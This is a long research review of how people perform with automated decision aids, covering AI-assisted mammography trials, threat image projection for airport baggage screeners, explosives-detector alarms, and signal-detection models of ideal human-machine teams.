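American clinics cannot assume that they would get MASAI's results. One radiologist normally reads each mammogram in the United States, so there is no second reading for AI to eliminate. Clinics there need to know whether one reader does better with AI than without it. MASAI did not test this because, like Gilbert's trial of CAD, it had no group with a single unaided reader.

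Other differences matter too. MASAI's radiologists were mostly very experienced, recalled few women, and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. They used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Hernström and colleagues list the low recall rate and the reliance on single vendors as limits on how far the results apply elsewhere. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a programme should test AI on its own images before using it. For example, when researchers connected Google's system to 12 British screening sites, its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier data, and they had to reset its thresholds. In *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, the American radiologists Milch and Lee (2025) discuss what evidence is still needed.

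The American physician Eric Topol, who wants AI used on all mammograms, expects it to save a lot of work by taking over very low-risk scans, even where only one radiologist reads each scan. He may well be right, but with a single reader, no radiologist would look at those scans. AI-STREAM is the most relevant study for American clinics because it tested single readers, but it was not a randomised trial. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara in RCTs* lists randomised trials of the company's system under way in Norway and the United States.

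England's trial, EDITH, is at an earlier stage. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch at 30 sites on 23 November 2026, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* describes it as about to begin recruiting. The college welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. If EDITH follows women for as long as MASAI did, it will not have results on interval cancers before 2029.

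## What does threat image projection show about airport screeners?

Airports have no equivalent of a cancer registry to reveal the threats screeners missed, so many rely on threat image projection (TIP), which inserts recorded images of threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

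TIP is software that tests and trains screeners. Unlike an explosives detector, it does not look for threats, and it gives no hint before the screener has decided. Airports use it to show screeners threats more often, to give them feedback, and to measure how well each of them performs. There is fairly good evidence that it can measure individual performance, but the evidence that more frequent threats and feedback improve detection comes mostly from laboratories.

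### How TIP works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe the system at a large European airport. There was a library of about 1,000 threat images for each of two types of X-ray machine. At least 60% of the images were of bombs, and each object appeared from four angles. The process has these steps:

1. The software selects a bag at random and a threat image at random. Airports usually set it to do this for 1% to 4% of bags.
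2. It merges the threat into the bag's X-ray image at a random position.
3. The screener inspects the image as usual, and presses a button if it seems to contain a prohibited item.
4. A message immediately tells the screener whether the software had inserted a threat. If the screener misses an inserted threat, a message reports that too.
5. After an inserted threat, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. If the screener pressed the button and there was no inserted threat, a colleague searches the bag or tests it for explosives.
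6. The system records a hit or a miss under the screener's name.

A screener who inspects six bags a minute for 20 minutes will see between one and five inserted threats.

In this version of TIP, only the threat is artificial. Another version shows X-ray images of whole bags, which experts have prepared in advance with or without a threat inside. Airports first used these images for hold baggage, because those screeners often work out of sight of passengers and cannot tell that a bag on the screen does not exist. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger considered it impossible to use prepared bags at checkpoints, where screeners see the luggage. Some airports have since moved cabin baggage screening to remote rooms. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (2024), Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues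 studied an airport that uses prepared images for cabin baggage, on average one for every 50 bags.

An airport can measure false alarms properly only with prepared bags, because it knows which of them are harmless. Rejecting a passenger's bag may be correct, since the bag may contain something prohibited, most often a large bottle of liquid. Systems that insert threat images into X-rays of passengers' bags usually count these rejections without recording what the search found. They therefore produce a hit rate but no false alarm rate, and d′ cannot be calculated without both.

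### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

The prevalence effect also occurs in trained screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues of newly trained US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers. The officers missed more threats in simulated bags when threats were rare. After a block of bags with frequent threats and feedback, they found more of the rare threats than before and were more willing to say a threat was present.

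An airport that uses TIP to add threats to the images of 2% of bags makes threats 4,000 times as common as guns were at American checkpoints in 2018. But 2% is still close to the prevalence at which people missed so many targets in the early experiment by Wolfe's group. At its usual rates, TIP may therefore reduce the prevalence effect but is unlikely to remove it.

In another laboratory study, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Becker's group tested a method closer to TIP by inserting single test targets, with feedback, at random throughout the task. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. With the test targets, they found more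 of the other, rare Ts, and false alarms did not rise.

In a second experiment, students searched for two targets, a T and an O, and the experimenters varied how often each appeared as a test target. When all the test targets were of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. In a third experiment, the experimenters tracked the students' eyes. The hit rate rose from 68% to about 76% with test targets. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent test target, but they did not look at more of each image.

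If the same is true of screeners, TIP may help them only with threats that resemble those in the library, which would not include a new kind of weapon until somebody added it. At the airport that Buser's group studied, bombs made up most of the library, and objects other than bombs, guns and knives made up between 5% and 14%.

These experiments support the principle behind TIP, but their conditions were more favourable than an airport's. Becker's group added 50 test targets to 250 ordinary trials in the first experiment, which raised the overall prevalence from 10% to 25%, whereas TIP raises it from almost nothing to a few per cent. People also seldom mistake an L for a T once they look at it, so there was little room for false alarms to increase, but X-ray images are more ambiguous. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in simulated breast screening, inserted test cases did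 not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

There seems to be no published evidence that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. The field studies used TIP to measure performance and did not compare screeners working with and without it. A direct test would insert TIP images at different rates at different checkpoints, then send people through with real prohibited items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 79% to 84%, researchers would need about 940 of these covert tests in each group. That is more than most single airports could manage in a year, but the TSA was carrying out about 6,500 a year in the mid-2010s.

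The evidence that feedback helps is also mostly indirect. Research on other jobs has found that regular feedback improves motivation. But a fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that test targets help because people come to think that targets are more common, and that feedback alone does not produce the benefit. The effect may also depend on when people get feedback. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every image strengthened the prevalence effect, but that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, whereas TIP gives feedback only after inserted threats and after alarms.

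At the airport in the 2025 study, the average TIP hit rate rose over four years. The rise may have come from feedback, from training and experience, or from screeners recognising images from the library. An average screener saw 345 inserted threats every six months, or about 2,800 over the four years. The two libraries together held roughly 500 objects at a time, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Many screeners must therefore have seen the same objects several times.

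TIP may also teach screeners to assume that a bag is safe when the message shows that no threat was inserted, because almost every bomb they see at work is an inserted one. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason airports still need covert tests, which remind screeners that a bag could contain a real threat.

### Workload, fatigue and night shifts

TIP is more reliable for comparing working conditions, because combining thousands of inserted threats evens out chance differences between images. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's TIP data to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. Screeners' hit rate stayed stable when they inspected few images a minute, but when they inspected more than 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The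 share of threats missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, reports that the decline began at ten minutes in what appears to be the same study.

The European limit of 20 minutes seems to come from research on simpler monitoring tasks. Buser's group tested longer sessions over four months at an airport where screeners worked in a remote room. It randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to continue with the usual 20. The analysis covered 436,512 images inspected by 22 screeners working the longer sessions and 19 working the usual ones. In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high. Buser's group concluded that airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

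However, screeners in the first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The results for later minutes therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. If an airport required everyone to work for 40 minutes, hit rates might fall further than they did in the study.

The study also shows why the lack of a false alarm rate matters. The longer screeners worked, the faster they decided and the fewer bags they rejected. They may have been demanding more evidence before rejecting a bag, or getting better at recognising harmless objects. The TIP data could not show which, because they did not include what the bag searches found. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test that could separate the two explanations. During an hour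 of work, the amount of evidence screeners required changed, but their ability to tell threats from harmless objects did not decline.

In a study of night work, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners, including 82,251 on TIP images. The study included bag searches, so they could estimate false alarms as the share of all bags that screeners rejected without the search confirming a prohibited item. Hit rates did not differ significantly between night, early morning and standard morning shifts, but false alarms were slightly more common on the night and early morning shifts, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had measured only hit rates.

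### How many inserted threats does it take to judge one screener?

Judging an individual screener is harder than comparing shifts, because each screener sees different threats in different bags and some get easier images by chance. A score is useful only if it is reliable, meaning that a screener who does well on one set of images tends to do well on another.

Hofer and Schwaninger tested this in 2005 by correlating 333 cabin-baggage screeners' hit rates on even dates with their hit rates on odd dates. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean that scores on even dates were no help in predicting scores on odd dates. With seven months of data, the correlation was 0.33. Correlations between successive months were somewhat higher, but none exceeded 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw whole prepared bags, the correlation between even and odd dates was 0.70 after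 one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

Part of the difference probably arose because the cabin-baggage test was too easy. Nearly all the screeners had very high hit rates, so the differences between them were mostly due to chance. The prepared bags were harder, and each bomb was always in the same position in the same bag, which removed some of the random variation in difficulty. The study did not record how many images each person had seen, so it could not show how much data would be enough.

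Buser and colleagues answered that question with 1,199,838 TIP events, meaning single displays of an inserted threat, from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

To estimate it, they randomly divided each screener's events into two equal sets, correlated the hit rates across screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then tested whether the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for written tests, could predict the reliability of a larger number of events. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

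r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

If 93 events give a reliability of 0.7, twice as many give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. Reaching 0.9 takes about 360 events, nearly four times as many as the original 93. The formula assumes that all the items measure the same ability, which was uncertain for threats that appear at random in all kinds of bags, but its predictions closely matched the observed values.

| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Events needed, eighth half-year | Screeners with too few events, first → eighth half-year |
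|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 16% → 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 25% → 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 52% → 100% |

The number of events needed doubled because hit rates rose towards the maximum and the differences between screeners shrank. Buser's group recommends replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%. Some screeners also worked part-time elsewhere or used machines outside the study, which explains part of the rise in the last column.

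A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual call for at least 0.8, and TIP scores often lead to such decisions. Under European rules, many airports send screeners with low scores for extra training, and they must pass a test before they can screen again. Some airports also pay rewards or impose penalties. In the United States, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains, local TSA directors have to check TIP results every month and send officers below a target score for retraining. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

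A month is probably too short to judge an officer's scores reliably. The average screener in the European study saw 345 events per half-year, or about 58 a month. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, scores based on 58 events would have had a reliability of about 0.6 in the first half-year and 0.4 in the last. If American officers saw similar numbers of comparable images, about half the variation in their monthly scores was noise, and the TSA would have retrained some competent officers while overlooking weaker ones.

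A screener's hit rate depends on both skill and criterion, meaning how readily the screener raises an alarm, and more data would not solve this problem either. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin-baggage screeners almost never raised an alarm on bags without an inserted threat, while one did so for 19% of them. Suppose two screeners both have a d′ of 2.5, but one wrongly rejects 2% of harmless bags and the other 15%. The first will find 67% of threats and the second 93%. With the slope of 0.6 that Sterchi's group used for baggage images, the second screener would find about 85%, still 18 points more than the first.

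An airport that scores screeners only on hits rewards them for rejecting more bags. This may be acceptable if the airport wants caution above all and can handle the extra searches. But a low TIP score does not show whether a screener needs to learn what bombs look like or needs to be more willing to reject bags, and the two problems require different training.

### Do TIP scores predict performance in covert tests?

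A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport. Each test used an item hidden in a bag, and screeners found the item in 79% of the tests.

Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to find the items in covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. If an average screener finds 79% of items, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one a standard deviation below average about 72%. This is strong evidence that TIP measures something relevant, although the analysis was not strictly a forecast, because it used TIP results from before each covert test and from up to six months after it.

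Results were less clear in an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017), which found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one set of data and none in another. Buser's group averaged more than 1,000 TIP events per screener, so its TIP scores were unusually precise. But each screener had taken only two or three covert tests, far too few to judge one person.

Detection depended much more on how well the item was hidden than on who was looking. The airport graded the tests by difficulty, and in the statistical model the odds of finding an item were about eight times as high in the easiest tests as in the hardest. For guns at one group of checkpoints, the model implies that an average screener would find about 82% in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the airport's staff reviewed each test's difficulty after they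 knew the result and may have been inclined to call a test hard if the screener had failed it.

The average hit rate in threat image projection (TIP) was higher than the 79% in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of inserted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. TIP scores are useful for ranking screeners and tracking changes over time, but they overstate how many real threats an airport would stop.

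### Threats that look out of place

TIP scores may be higher partly because some inserted threats look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports how 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport. They judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, or flaws left by the insertion, such as a threat that seemed to pass through a solid object like the heel of a shoe, or one that lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They thought 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these faults.

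Most of the faults were in images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. The screeners found fault with 65% of those images, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases. A tray has few objects to cover a bomb or make it look as if it belongs there.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether the artefacts made threats easier to find. They mixed the same 600 images with images without threats and showed them to 83 other screeners. Screeners were more likely to find threats at an odd angle, probably because an object pointing in a different direction from its neighbours attracts attention. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the threat before seeing that its position is impossible.

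The overall effect was small. Using a model, the researchers estimated that removing all badly aligned threats would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. This estimate depends on correlations between features of existing images, and an experiment that changed only the angle would be more convincing. Still, screeners at the airport found 88% of the inserted threats, and only about one in six of those inserted was badly aligned, so the screeners cannot have been relying mainly on this flaw.

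Simple bags distorted the results much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A bomb smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so airports could make TIP more realistic by inserting fewer threats into simple images. This would also reduce the artefacts, which occurred in 24% of all images but only 6% of those with at least medium complexity. Software can estimate complexity from the amount of clutter and the share of the image too dense to see through, but it must be calibrated for each X-ray system.

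### What American auditors found

The TSA screened about two billion bags at nearly 440 airports in the 2014 fiscal year, so it had a much larger potential source of TIP data than any European airport. But GAO found that the data were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, because some systems were incompatible and results did not upload automatically. GAO considered them too unreliable to describe national trends. The TSA had not done a national analysis of the data it did have, so it could not use them to find out which threats officers missed most often. It agreed to collect complete data and analyse them nationally.

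Covert tests had problems too. In one of its two programmes, the TSA had local volunteers and staff, whom the officers were not supposed to recognise, carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the agency concluded that earlier results from one programme were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. The European airport in the study by Buser's group also organised its own covert tests. If those tests were similarly lenient, its screeners would have found fewer than 79% of items in stricter ones.

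In spring 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, ran separate covert tests. Because of the failure rates, the secretary ordered new procedures and further training for all officers. About 98% had completed an eight-hour course by the end of the fiscal year. GAO's public report omits pass rates for tests with prohibited items because they are sensitive or classified.

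*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, a figure that appears to come from press reports about the inspector general's tests. It is not comparable with the 21% miss rate in the European covert tests, which covers only items hidden in bags. According to GAO, the inspector general's testers were probing the limits of the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures. The checkpoint could therefore have failed a test even if the officer at the X-ray screen made no mistake.

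## How well do baggage screeners use automated alarms?

Unlike TIP, an explosives detector is meant to help screeners find threats. In experiments, its alarms helped professional screeners find explosives that are hard to recognise, but made little difference with bombs they could already find. The screeners also ignored many correct alarms. The research group that ran most of these experiments recommends a further search of every bag that sets off an alarm, even if the screener thinks the bag is harmless.

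### Who decides about an alarm?

A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and trained screeners learn to recognise these parts. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a bare explosive, which is only the charge, often looks like harmless organic material in an X-ray image, and an attacker could add the other parts after passing the checkpoint.

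CASRA reports that airports in most countries use automated decision, which sends every bag with an alarm to secondary search. Some countries instead use on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener judges the alarm, to limit the number of searches. Under automated decision, a detector with a false alarm rate of 20% would send one harmless bag in five to secondary search, which CASRA considers impractical. It cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint with a 5% rate could test every bag with an alarm for traces without extra staff.

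Under either procedure, the screener still has to inspect every image for guns, knives and the bombs that the detector misses.

### Correct alarms that screeners ignored

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested how 122 screeners responded to detectors of different quality (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*). The screeners searched simulated cabin baggage for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. One simulated detector resembled the models then in use. Another raised fewer false alarms but found fewer explosives. The last imitated a policy of switching the detector on for only a quarter of bags. The table combines CASRA's figures with each detector's d′, calculated from its hit and false alarm rates.

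| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current models | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs whichever detector they had, including the one that marked only 21% of explosives. They were confident about these bombs and relied on their own judgement. They were less confident about bare explosives and found fewer of them unaided. The two detectors with a d′ of 1.9 helped a great deal with these.

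Even so, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives when they worked with the 86% detector. They therefore found about 43% of the bare explosives with an alarm and at most the 14% that the detector missed, for a maximum of about 57%. Sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search would have caught 86%.

But the screeners also cleared most of the false alarms. Their own false alarm rate was only slightly higher than without a detector, and about the same with all three detectors. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. Their lower hit rate does not by itself show that they were worse than the machine at telling explosives from harmless material. But to match the machine's d′ with a hit rate of 57%, they would have had to flag no more than 4% of harmless bags, and their actual hit rate was probably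 lower.

People who experience many false alarms stop responding to correct ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. For all three detectors, the share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the share that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The detectors with hit rates of 86% and 60% were equally good at separating explosives from harmless items, but screeners accepted 28% of alarms from the first and 48% from the second.

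The screeners were right to treat these two detectors differently. An alarm from the 86% detector is 4.3 times as likely on a bag with explosives as on one without (86 ÷ 20), while an alarm from the 60% detector is 12 times as likely (60 ÷ 5). If a screener thinks a bag has a 10% chance of containing explosives, then by Bayes' rule an alarm should raise that to 32% with the 86% detector and to 57% with the 60% detector. The screeners' mistake was in which alarms they accepted. When 30% of alarms are correct, a screener who accepts 30% of them makes no errors only if those are the correct ones.

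At work, a much smaller share of the alarms screeners see are correct. CASRA estimates that TIP and covert tests together put simulated explosives in 1–2% of the images a screener inspects. If the share is 1.5% and detectors respond to simulated explosives as they would to real ones, the PPV would be about 6% for the 86% detector and about 15% for the 60% detector. Newer machines based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray views, may bring false alarm rates below 5%. With a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the PPV would still be only 21%.

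Huegli's group recommends that airports tell screeners to send on every bag that triggers an alarm if fewer than half of alarms are correct (a PPV below 50%). At 1.5% prevalence, a detector with an 85% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of 1.3% to reach a PPV of 50%, so in practice the recommendation covers nearly every detector an airport could buy.

### Bombs that set off no alarm

European rules let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags if the airport's detector meets a certain standard. This speeds up the queue, but it makes the images harder to read. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), 100 screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs that the researchers had built into laptops and other electrical goods, such as kettles. One group inspected the devices in trays, without a detector. A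 second group also inspected them in trays, but with a detector that had a 75% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate. A third group had the same detector, but inspected the devices inside packed bags.

Screeners found more bombs in trays when they had the detector. With packed bags, they ignored many correct alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that set off no alarm, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the machine. Screeners may have trusted the detector too little when it gave an alarm and too much when it did not, a problem radiologists also had with CAD.

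The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for ignored alarms. Each screener saw only 16 bombs, four of which set off no alarm. A bomb hidden in a laptop in a full suitcase is also hard to see, with or without a detector. The study had no group that inspected packed bags without a detector, so it could not show whether screeners missed bombs because they relied on the detector or because the bombs were hard to see.

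Screeners find many of the bombs the detector misses when the bombs' parts are easier to see. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the detector gave an alarm for 48 of 64 bombs, and screeners found between 90% and 93% of all 64. Even if they found all 48 bombs that set off the alarm, they would still have found at least 60% of the other 16. They took only about 3.4 seconds to reject a bag with a bomb.

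### Alarms in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment was mainly about miscues. An explosives detector that frames a harmless object in a bag with a knife may distract the screener from the knife, although nobody designed the machine to find knives. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99, leaving out those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete data. The detector had a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate in all three groups, but its 32 wrong alarms fell on different bags:

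- In the false-alarm group, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- In the miscue group, 16 were on bags with guns and 16 on bags with knives.
- In the mixed group, 16 were on harmless bags, eight on bags with guns and eight on bags with knives.

Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups detected knives about eight percentage points less often than those in the false-alarm group. Miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, though the mixed group found slightly fewer guns than the false-alarm group. The groups did not differ significantly in detecting bombs.

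The size of the effect on knives is puzzling. Half of the 32 knives came with a miscue in the miscue group, but only a quarter did in the mixed group. If miscues caused the whole difference, each one must have lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 percentage points in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue group learned that a wrong alarm always meant a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, and so kept looking. Chance may also have put slightly weaker screeners in the mixed group, since that group did worse with guns as well.

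Miscues should be much less common at work than in this experiment. If a detector has a 7% false alarm rate, whether or not the bag also contains a knife, only about 7% of bags with knives will have a miscue. A loss of 16 to 32 points on those bags is a loss of one or two points overall. Huegli's group expects each miscue to do more harm when targets are rare, so the true loss could be larger. Even so, ignored alarms are a stronger reason than miscues to take the decision away from the screener.

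An earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found a larger effect. According to Huegli and colleagues, students who searched greyscale X-ray images for knives benefited from cues that pointed to the right place but missed most of the knives when the cue was wrong. Greyscale images are harder to search than the coloured ones that airports use. The aid was also designed to detect the same thing the students were searching for, so they had reason to rely on its mark alone. A screener who sees a red frame for explosives knows that it doesn't show whether there is a knife elsewhere in the bag.

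In her dissertation on the same topic, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (2005), Goh also tested people after taking the aid away. Those who had worked with an aid did better than those who had never had one. The advantage was greatest for people whose aid had circled the suspect object and been right more often. Eye tracking showed that people with circles had spent longer looking at the target, which may have helped them learn what it looked like. The experiment covered only two sessions, so it cannot show whether years of work with a detector would weaken a screener's skills.

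### Who benefits, and whether to take the decision away

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified screeners with students who had never done the job. Half of each group had an aid for detecting guns and knives, whose cues they could switch off. The aid never missed a target, but some of its alarms were on harmless bags or in the wrong place.

| | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
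|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Targets marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

Students improved with the aid but still performed far worse than screeners working without it. The aid hardly changed the screeners' d′, but it lowered their criterion, so they were more willing to report a threat. Their average d′ and criterion correspond to a rise in hit rate from about 76% to 84% and in false alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. In several studies of CAD, radiologists also made more positive calls without discriminating any better.

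The screeners followed the aid more often than the students did, although they gained less from it. They reported a target after 76% of its alarms, compared with 58% for students, and cleared 96% of the bags it had cleared, compared with 88%. Chavaillaz's group suggests that screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already seen. But screeners were also better at finding targets, so they would have agreed with a mostly correct aid more often than students did even if they had ignored it. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid never switched its cues on. With 15 people in each condition, the difference between screeners and students in how much d′ improved was only borderline significant.

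Experience also mattered when Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues tested an automated explosives detector with screeners at two international airports (*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, 2018). The more experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without the detector, and it improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with about a year of experience found more of both with the detector.

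Hättenschwiler's group also found that detection was better with automated decision than with on-screen alarm resolution, and worst with no detector. False alarms were slightly more frequent with automated decision, but the group considered the rate acceptable for an airport.

A calculation shows why automated decision does better and how many extra searches it causes. Suppose a screener working alone would find half of the bare explosives and reject 3% of harmless bags, and that the screener's errors are independent of the detector's. Under automated decision, a bag is searched if either the screener or the detector flags it. With the 86% detector, this would catch 93% of bare explosives, but 22% of harmless bags would be searched. With the 60% detector, the figures would be 80% and 8%, which is much closer to the number of searches that a checkpoint can handle.

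Automated decision suits airports because a search usually settles whether the alarm was right. A false alarm then delays the passenger by a few minutes, but they still catch the flight. Automated decision would also reduce the harm from miscues, since whoever opens the bag may find a knife.

### How good could a team be?

The experiments show that screeners waste some of the machine's evidence. To say how much, researchers compare them with an ideal team, which combines a person's evidence and a machine's evidence as well as is mathematically possible. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the standard formula:

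d′ team = √(d′ human² + d′ machine²)

If a screener has a d′ of 2.0 and the machine has a d′ of 1.5, an ideal team of the two would have a d′ of √(4 + 2.25), or 2.5. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the screener alone would find 64% of targets and the team would find 80%.

The formula comes from weighting each of the two pieces of evidence by its d′ and adding them. In the example, a target raises the person's evidence by 2.0 standard deviations and the machine's by 1.5, so the weighted sum rises by 2.0² + 1.5² = 6.25. The sum's standard deviation is √6.25, or 2.5, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives the team's d′ of 2.5.

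This result requires four assumptions:

- The evidence follows bell curves of equal spread with and without a target.
- The person's errors and the machine's errors are independent.
- The person can see how strong the machine's evidence is.
- The person weights the two pieces of evidence correctly.

Sterchi's group found that the assumption of equal spread fails for baggage images. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because the person and the machine look at the same image. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible d′ in the example falls from 2.5 to about 2.1. At a correlation of 0.75, the machine adds nothing to what the screener could do alone. CAD tended to miss the same cancers as radiologists, so it had less room to improve their results than the formula suggests.

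A yes-or-no alarm lowers the ceiling too, because it hides whether the machine was almost certain or only just over its threshold. The best response is to use two criteria, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is none. For this case, Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible results and found a formula that fits them closely:

d′ team ≈ √(d′ human² + d′ machine² − 0.3 × d′ human × d′ machine)

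For 2.0 and 1.5, this gives 2.3. The calculation assumes that the machine's threshold is the best one for the team. That may not be true of an airport's detector, because regulators set the hit rate it must reach.

A person and an automated aid can gain the most from working together when they are about equally good. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2, the best possible team reaches only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If the person gives the aid too little weight, the team does worse than the aid would alone. Ignoring a poor aid barely hurts performance, but trusting it too much can make the team worse than the person alone. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that a team has little to gain and much to lose when one member is far better than the other.

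### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal in three experiments with a total of 113 participants, recruited at an Australian university. Participants had to say which colour was more common in a square of random orange and blue dots, with 52% in one colour and 48% in the other. An aid that was right 93% of the time, with a d′ of 3, gave its answer first. The aid's errors were independent of the participants' by design, so shared errors could not explain a poor result.

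Participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time. The table shows how much higher or lower their d′ would have been if they had followed various rules.

| Rule for combining the two judgements | d′ compared with actual performance |
|---|---|
| Weight both sources of evidence ideally | 1.00 higher |
| Make the best use of a yes-or-no answer | 0.69 higher |
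| Say yes if either says yes | 0.46 higher |
| Always follow whichever is better | 0.29 higher |
| Use the aid's answer 93% of the time, their own otherwise | 0.11 higher |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 0.27 lower |

Under automated decision, an airport treats a bag as suspect if either the screener or the machine flags it. This rule is far from ideal because it ignores the confidence of each, but it still did clearly better than participants' own judgement. This fits what Hättenschwiler's group found with professional screeners and X-ray images.

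Participants were more willing to answer yes after the aid indicated yes and less willing after it indicated no, but they shifted their criterion for answering yes only about half as far as they should have. The statistical model behind this estimate fitted the data about as well as one in which people followed the aid on some trials and ignored it on others, so the psychological process remains uncertain.

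The obvious remedies did not help. In two of the experiments, participants who saw a number for the strength of the aid's evidence did no better than those who saw only its answer. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. In 2019 the same researchers tried other ways of presenting the aid's evidence and found that the format had no effect on how much participants depended on the aid (*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*).

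A later study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the aid's reliability. People benefited from aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time but not from one that was right 60% of the time. The 60% aid could have helped very little even if participants had used it perfectly. Its d′ would be only about 0.5, so a person with an unaided d′ of 2.0 could reach at most 2.06 by using it.

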